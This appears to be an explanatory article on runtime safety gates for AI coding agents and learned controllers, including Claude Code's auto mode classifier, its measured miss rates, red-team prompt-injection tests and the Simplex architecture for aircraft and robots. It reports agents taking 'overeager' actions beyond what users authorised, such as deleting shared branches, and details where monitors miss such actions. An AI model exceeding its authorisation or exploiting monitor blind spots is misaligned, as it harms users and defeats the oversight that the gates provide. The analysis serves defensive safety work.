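The failure set may be the hardest part to define. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Whether the deletion would have been harmful depends on what the user intended, which they never wrote down.

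### Hard limits from sandboxes and rules

Engineers can still rule out some actions entirely. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the agent's tools run. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent can't send data over the network, so the miss rate for that kind of action is zero, provided the sandbox has no flaw. But the sandbox also stops the agent from downloading a library it needs. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

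Fixed rules can be more selective. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes rule-based checks on every tool call an agent makes. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets feedback and can try again. Once it runs out of retries, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

However, a user who allows every Python script has effectively switched off their own gate, because a script can do whatever the user can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users had allowed all shell commands by June 2026, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

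### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode hands most of the decisions to a gate with four steps:

1. An allowlist accepts tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also accepts actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
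2. The gate accepts edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them with version control.
3. A language model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If this fast filter flags an action, the same model considers the same input again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer decides.

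The failure set for the last two steps is written in English, with more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, leaking it, weakening security or skipping a review. It also lists exceptions and the code repositories and services the user trusts. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

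The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate detector scans these results and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the miss rate fell, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

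Missing information causes the same kind of problem here as in the maze, where the planner's latent omitted the block. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic has since added some context, such as the current status of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a graphical interface. The gate receives the interface's current state, the user's instruction and the proposed action.

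When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The usual backup policy is therefore another attempt by the same agent. A wrong refusal typically adds only one retry, but retries give the agent more chances to propose a hazardous action that the classifier accepts.

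### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to send private data outside (exfiltration).

| Actions | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls by employees | 10,000 | Wrongly refused | 8.5% | 0.4% |
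| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic set is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but nobody knows how closely those cases resemble real ones.

The 52 cases entered the set because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so hazards that everyone overlooked are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the classifier receives. The miss rate might well be higher on a fresh set of hazards.

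In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better forecast of what the command does wouldn't help in these cases, because the uncertainty is about which outcomes belong in the failure set.

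The reasoning stage cuts wrong refusals by a factor of about 21 but raises misses on overeager actions by a factor of about 2.6. If one call in 1,000 is hazardous, it avoids about 81 wrong refusals per 1,000 calls and lets through about 0.1 more hazards. This is worthwhile only if a missed hazard does less harm than about 780 wrong refusals. If each wrong refusal wastes 30 seconds, that is six and a half hours of work. The trade therefore makes sense for mistakes that take an afternoon to repair, but not for deleting a company's production database.

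On its own, the fast filter would wrongly refuse 8.5% of calls, so an agent would reach 20 wrong refusals after about 235 calls. Long sessions would keep stopping to ask the user, which auto mode was meant to avoid.

### Comparing the gate with human approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, after several comparisons with manual approval. For the largest, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

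The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The full breakdown can be derived from the figures Anthropic published.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier accepted** | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows what a person would add to the gate. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring both to approve every command would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

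The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Still, people may be more careful with their own code than with a vendor's test project. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is much less certain than it would be with 1,053 independent cases.

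Anthropic's comparison of real sessions addresses the first of these concerns. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds differently. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

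Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the successful attacks and improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the held-out attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic studied, though the new misses show that an update can also make the gate worse on particular cases.

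Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test how agents respond to content with planted instructions. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. A gate had a clearer effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

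### What beating a human approver justifies

These results strongly support using a classifier in place of permission requests that people approve out of habit. The classifier is clearly better than a tired user who catches one dangerous command in seven.

These results are much weaker support for giving agents access to systems they couldn't use before. The alternative there is not using the agent at all, so the gate's own miss rate matters, not how much better it does than a person. A miss rate of 11% is slightly too high even for SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten. Even if the classifier had caught all 52 overeager actions, the test would only have shown a miss rate below about 6% on such actions.

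Unattended agents may also propose more dangerous commands. In the tester study, the classifier accepted about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did, so if agents proposed eight times as many, the same number would get through as under human approval. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which suggests a much smaller increase, but agents that run overnight could take far more actions than anyone would have approved by hand. As in a fleet of robots, all users' agents share one gate, so they are all exposed to the same misses.

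Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though the testers caught so little. People review some things more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject plans because they are poor rather than dangerous, so this difference doesn't prove that reviewers would notice dangers. It does suggest that reviewing one important change is a different safeguard from reviewing a fiftieth request, which is the only kind of review the tester study measured.

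### Models that return probabilities

Auto mode's classifier outputs only yes or no, so it has no probabilities to calibrate. *Decision models*, a newer kind of product, return a probability for each answer in a fixed set. Microsoft introduced one in October, and its announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), describes the model's outputs as calibrated.

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a post on the company's community site, shows how to use the model as a gate. In one example, a user asks an agent to refund a damaged $45 item, and the agent proposes a refund of $450. The gate sends the model the task, what the agent has read, the proposed action and five questions, including whether the action is within the task and whether it is destructive. Ordinary code then compares the answers with thresholds and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The check takes about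 85 milliseconds, so a developer could run it on every action.

Most published evidence of calibration comes from other tasks. A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) gives Microsoft's own results on 36 benchmarks with about 147,000 questions. Decision-1 had the highest average accuracy, 83.5%, and the third-best calibration score, 92.2. An average over such varied questions can't show whether a 0.1% forecast of harm from a shell command is right.

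In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, Kim and Qardahji (2026) tested the model for Microsoft on a task closer to gating, judging whether AI responses were good enough. With a threshold of 0.75, it missed 22% of the bad responses and rejected 30% of the good ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 31% and rejected 21%. Kim and Qardahji warn that the model's probability "isn't the chance that the verdict is right". When that probability was within 0.15 of the 0.75 threshold, only 51% of the verdicts were correct.

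That 51% isn't evidence of poor calibration. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of being good, and the model correctly outputs 70%. A threshold of 75% rejects the response, and that rejection is right only 30% of the time. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts could therefore give about 50% correct verdicts near this threshold.

An outside test of a rival model, Jev, does compare stated confidence with accuracy. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had the model sort messages into 77 categories. Its answers were right 44% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.6 to 0.7, and 97.5% of the time when it was 1.0. Fitting a temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. The 97.5% is more worrying for a gate, because if a model is wrong once in 40 times when it reports certainty, its stated confidence is little use for enforcing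 a threshold of one in 10,000.

Developers can choose a threshold from labelled cases instead of relying on the probabilities being accurate. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent and found that the default threshold of 0.5 often worked poorly. With a better threshold, three of the six could catch at least 80% of the failed runs with at least 80% of their alarms correct. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft also advises developers to test the model and its thresholds on examples from their own use. In November, Microsoft (2026) released a successor, Decision-1.1, which it says is better calibrated.

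### Stopping an agent before its next step

PROACT-Agent, a gate from researchers at the carmaker Changan and an independent colleague, checks the whole record of a session. It runs after a tool returns its result and before the agent's language model responds, and it ends the session if the record looks unsafe.

This timing works well when the danger comes from outside the agent, because the gate can stop the agent before it acts on a planted instruction. In 10,439 simulated attacks, the gate reduced the success rate from 20.8% to 0.4%. But the gate can't undo a call that has already run. If the agent itself deletes the wrong folder, the gate may not be able to detect the mistake until the folder is gone.

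Jia and colleagues also found that the gate missed 3.8% of unsafe records when the test records came from the same four collections as the training records, and 12.3% when they trained it on two collections and tested it on the other two. Other language models supplied the labels, and the researchers haven't had people systematically check whether the labels mark the right moment to stop.

The gate also stopped seven of 97 harmless sessions, or 7.2%. Auto mode's 0.4% isn't directly comparable because it is a rate per call. If wrong refusals are independent, 0.4% per call affects about 7% of sessions after 19 calls. The larger difference is that PROACT-Agent ends the session, while auto mode lets the agent try something else. Like auto mode's classifier, PROACT-Agent outputs a label rather than a probability.

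### Forecasting what an action will do

Other gates use a language model to predict an action's consequences before it runs, much as a reachability gate uses equations of motion. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested this approach with four agents. The model that ran each agent also made its forecasts. If a forecast looked dangerous, the gate blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The table compares results without and with the gate on digital work and simulated household tasks.

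| Agent's model | Digital work: keeping to the rules (0–100) | Digital work: task completion (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

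With the gate, all four agents followed the rules better in digital work, but only one completed more household tasks safely. The gate also increased the text the models had to process about sixfold in digital work and threefold in household tasks.

The forecasts may not have caused the improvement. When the researchers replaced the content of the Qwen agent's forecasts with irrelevant text, its rule-following score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When the researchers inverted the forecasts, the agent scored 90.1 for rule-following but only 13.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

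More accurate forecasts may not be enough either. In another test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the gate the actual result instead of a forecast. The Qwen agent scored 84.7 for keeping to the rules, about the same as its 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. One likely reason is that the copy showed only an action's immediate effect, and a harmless-looking step can still lead to a violation later. Forecasting further ahead is harder. In a separate test of seven models, several caught far fewer risky steps when they had to look more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most steps were safe.

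## Combining a learned predictor with a verified fallback

A learned gate that misses several hazards in a hundred is too unreliable to be the only protection against a catastrophe, but engineers can still use it alongside a verified gate. How much evidence of its reliability they need then depends on whether it can only refuse actions or can also allow actions that the verified gate would refuse.

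### Refusing more or accepting more

Suppose the cart's verified gate allows for wet ground by assuming that the brakes may slow the cart at only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the gate keeps the cart at least 12.5 m from the wall. The designers now add a camera and a network trained to recognise slippery floors.

They could let the network refuse actions that the verified gate would allow. If the network detects oil, which the gate's model leaves out, the cart slows down earlier. If it misses the oil, the cart does what it would have done without the network.

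They could instead let the network overrule the verified gate whenever the floor looks dry, which would allow the cart to coast to just over 10 m from the wall. If the network mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, the cart can be 11 m from the wall when it needs 12.5 m to stop.

Let V be the set of actions that the verified gate accepts, and L the set that the learned predictor accepts.

| Authority of the learned predictor | Actions that go through | Miss rate for hazards the model covers |
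|---|---|---|
| Restricting: both must accept | V ∩ L | Zero |
| Permitting: either may accept | V ∪ L | The learned predictor's own miss rate |

Let V be the set of actions that the safety proof covers and L the set that the learned predictor allows. If V contains no hazards, neither does V ∩ L, however bad the predictor is, because every action in V ∩ L is also in V. V ∪ L also contains actions that the proof doesn't cover, and the only evidence that those are safe is the predictor's track record.

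Restricting authority is harmless only if the backup policy is verified, because every extra refusal hands control to that policy. If the backup policy causes an accident once in 200 uses, a predictor that refuses an extra 10% of actions adds 0.5 accidents per 1,000 actions.

Permitting authority is easy to overlook when a learned component never evaluates actions itself. Suppose a verified gate gets the positions of pedestrians from a neural network. If the network fails to detect someone, the gate checks the car's path as if the road were empty and accepts it. The effect is the same as if a learned predictor had evaluated the path and missed the hazard.

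Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a gate's guarantee holds for any controller, including one that knows the true state and searches for the gate's mistakes. The gate has to determine a set of acceptable actions without relying on anything the controller tells it, and the controller must have no other route to the motors. The backup policy also needs its own certificate. Then

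**probability of failure during a mission ≤ sum over all steps of the probability that the accepted set contains any hazard + remaining risk in the backup's certificate**

With 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-million risk at each step, and a remaining risk of 0.0001, the bound is 0.0011. The risk at each step has to cover the whole set of candidate actions, because a planner with many candidates can find one that passes by mistake even if the miss rate for each action is low.

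### Two gates that each miss 5%

If neither gate has a proof, requiring both to accept an action can still help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same hazards, not just on how many each misses. Suppose each gate misses 50 of the same 1,000 hazards. The pair could miss anywhere from none, if the gates miss different hazards, to all 50, if they miss the same ones. Multiplying the two miss rates, which gives 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, is valid only if the gates' errors are independent.

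Even a modest correlation makes shared misses much more common. If ρ is the correlation between the two gates' misses, then

**share of hazards that both miss = 0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95**

With ρ = 0.3, this is about 1.7%, nearly seven times what it would be if the errors were independent. If each gate refuses 2% of safe actions, the pair refuses between 2% and 4%.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating components offers little protection against correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends combining different algorithms or different sensors. This should lower ρ, but developers still have to test the pair together. To show that the pair misses less than 0.25% of hazards, they need to test it on about 1,200 independent hazards and have it stop every one. Multiplying the two separate miss rates instead is risky. In Anthropic's tester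 study, human approvers caught far fewer of the classifier's misses than they would have if the errors were independent.

A verified gate and a learned one can complement each other even if their misses are not independent. Suppose the model behind the verified gate covers 900 of the 1,000 hazards, and the other 100 involve things it leaves out, such as cords. Together, the gates then miss none of the 900. But a learned gate with an overall miss rate of 5% misses 50 of the 1,000 hazards, and all 50 could be among the other 100. Its miss rate on those 100 would then be 50%. The engineers added the learned gate to catch these hazards, so they need to measure its miss rate on them.

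### How the Simplex architecture hands over control

The usual way to put a verified fallback behind an untrusted controller is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation. At each step:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
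2. The monitor predicts the next state and checks whether the backup policy could keep the system safe from there.
3. If so, the switching rule lets the action through. Otherwise it gives control to the backup policy.
4. The backup policy keeps control until a release condition is met, for instance until an aircraft is clear of the terrain.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose of adding a verified fallback is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller verifiable.

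The monitor has to allow for the time the switch takes. Suppose the cart's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the untrusted controller accelerates the cart from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² for all 0.3 seconds. The cart travels 3.1 m in that time and reaches 10.6 m/s, and it then needs another 11.2 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at least 14.3 m from the wall, although the stopping distance from 10 m/s is only 10 m.

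The monitor also has to distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. Suppose an action is safe on a dry floor and a hazard on a wet one. Wan and colleagues prove that

**miss rate on wet floors + refusal rate on dry floors ≥ 1 − d**

where d measures how different the sensor readings are, from 0 if wet and dry floors produce identical readings to 1 if their readings never overlap. If d is 0.3, a gate that misses 5% of the hazards on wet floors must refuse the same action on at least 65% of dry ones. This limit applies to verified gates as well as learned ones.

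The untrusted controller's freedom depends on the backup policy, because the controller can only operate in the region where engineers have certified the backup, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their design for mobile robots computes this region from current conditions and can switch between several backup controllers to enlarge it. The design kept the system safe when they injected faults, and when the untrusted controller was a network trained to imitate another controller.

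A learned component can propose the backup plan. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified planner keeps searching for a safe path to somewhere the vehicle can remain, such as a parking place. A verified check examines each path, and the system stores the latest one that passes. If the planner later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the stored one. The planner can be unverified because the system rejects any path that fails the check.

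Hobbs and colleagues warn that Simplex adds components that can fail and need testing, and they advise against using it where a simple controller would do the whole job.

### A verified fallback for fighter pilots

Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, is a Simplex design in which the untrusted controller is a person. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one calculated afresh each time, and this one matches what pilots learn in training.

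The designers also barred the gate from starting a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a system it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) quotes a count of 15 people. The difference probably comes from three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The Air Force's safety centre counts all three as saves, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considers only one definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a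 stealth fighter jet*.

These saves are strong evidence that the system is useful, but they don't establish a low miss rate. Even if the system had saved every aircraft that needed it, 11 saves would only rule out miss rates above about 24%. Confidence in a lower miss rate has to come from the design analysis and flight tests.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the fatalities in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These make up 75% of all F-16 fatalities, so about a quarter of the total would remain. Some of those are from mid-air collisions, which this gate is not designed to prevent. The laboratory says such collisions account for about 24% of aircraft losses.

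A crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can disable both a controller and its backup. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff. Within another 30 seconds, its navigation system and its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had both failed. The pilot, in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, could not tell which way was up, and ejected 710 feet above the ground and survived. Multiplying the failure rates of the instruments and Auto GCAS, as if they were independent, would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

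Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will fit Auto GCAS to two more types of aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force lets AI agents fly, with safety pilots on board who can take over. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, published by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. These included mock dogfights in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of an F-16 flown by a person. The safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI.

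Sixty flights without a disconnection show only that fewer than about 5% of flights would need one, assuming the flights were independent and the software stayed the same. The count covers only the manual switch, so it doesn't show how often any automatic limit intervened. Since no pilot needed the switch, the record also can't show how well a pilot would have recovered from a real failure.

The Air Force is now collecting more data. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six more F-16s that fly with autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics. A pilot handles the takeoff and can override the software at any time. Leaving the avionics alone keeps certification short, because engineers already trust them.

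An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, and its automatic backup may share components with the controller it replaces. In April 2026, a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, as the manufacturer's president explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A gate that checks where the aircraft should go offers no protection against such a fault if its backup policy sends commands through the same autopilot.

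### Letting a learned score choose among permitted actions

In a robot arm system published by Zhong and colleagues in August 2026, a learned predictor helps choose among actions but doesn't decide which are allowed. A planner or neural network proposes up to 16 candidate actions, and a learned score ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A model-based gate, called a shield, then removes every candidate that fails any of eight fixed checks, including checks for collisions, joint limits, forbidden areas and whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards. The robot carries out the highest-ranked candidate that remains, so the learned score can't bring back one that the shield has removed.

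If no candidate remains, the robot works through a list of fallbacks. It stops, backs up to an earlier position, looks for a new plan with more candidates, and finally asks a person.

A large penalty for predicted collisions couldn't replace the shield, because a dangerous action that the predictor wrongly rated as zero risk would receive no penalty. Zhong and colleagues set their collision predictor's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in the validation data, but it caught 86% in the test data.

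Separating the shield from the ranking also lets the robot proceed with the shield alone if the ranking arrives too late. On the robot's onboard computer, the shield takes 14 milliseconds and a full ranking takes about 590.

They ran 600 simulated episodes with each version of the system.

| Version | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
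| No shield or ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% |

Adding the ranking to the shield raised the completion rate by seven percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the combination's three-point gain over the ranking alone could be. Adding the shield to the ranking cut collisions from 9% to 3%, which is the shield's clearest benefit.

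The shield didn't prevent every collision. The robot collided in 3% of episodes when it used the learned ranking and in 7% when it chose at random among the candidates, although every action it carried out in both versions had passed the same checks. So the ranking probably prevented some collisions that the shield would have allowed, and no guarantee covers that part of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues say the shield guarantees only that actions pass its checks. A transparent obstacle or a person who steps in after the check can still cause an accident.

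### When stopping is dangerous

Everything so far depends on a backup policy that works. For a slow robot in an empty room, stopping is enough. An aeroplane can't stop, but it can circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. Hobbs and colleagues treat such repeating paths as safe sets, although an aeroplane can circle only until it runs out of fuel.

In other cases, the agent can only stop safely somewhere else. A car shouldn't brake on a railway crossing, so the gate on its actions has to keep the car from entering unless the exit is clear. This keeps a fallback available, but it can also make the system very cautious. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap in moderate highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

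Software engineers can often create a fallback where none existed. If a gate stops an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may be unusable. If the agent instead works on a copy and replaces the original only at the end, stopping it at any step before the replacement is harmless.

Backups can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate gates handle the two dangers, the drone may respond to the more urgent one by climbing across the boundary. A single gate that handles both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and verify.

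Sometimes no available action is safe. Suppose a car in the fast lane loses a sensor in fog. Stopping has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and continuing slowly to the next exit has a 0.2% chance. A gate that refuses any action with a risk above 0.1% would fall back to stopping, which is five times as likely to cause a crash. The gate should compare the two risks. But that comparison is only as accurate as the predicted probabilities, and if they come from a learned predictor, the predictor again has the authority to permit actions. If it estimates the risk of continuing at 0.2% when the true figure is 5%, nothing else will correct the mistake.

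### What standards accept

Standards for learned components mostly call for an argument supported by evidence rather than a single maximum error rate. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessment of that case. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for the product.

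In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components in road vehicles. It covers these components throughout their development and use, including how developers choose training data and monitor performance after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

Aviation was further behind at the end of 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for the industry, were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process for developing and certifying machine learning in aircraft. The European regulator EASA had published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist or work with a person, but it covered only models that stop learning before they enter service, and it left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal rules. Any of these documents may have changed since.

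ASTM F3269 sets out how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft function that developers can't fully verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft. The original 2017 version used the Simplex architecture, and the 2021 revision allowed other kinds of gate, such as those built on barrier functions. A developer can use a neural network as the untrusted controller because the developer verifies the monitor, the switching rule and the backup policy instead. A learned predictor fits this arrangement if it can only add refusals, but if it can accept actions that the verified monitor would refuse, it becomes part of the monitor and has to meet the same standard of proof.
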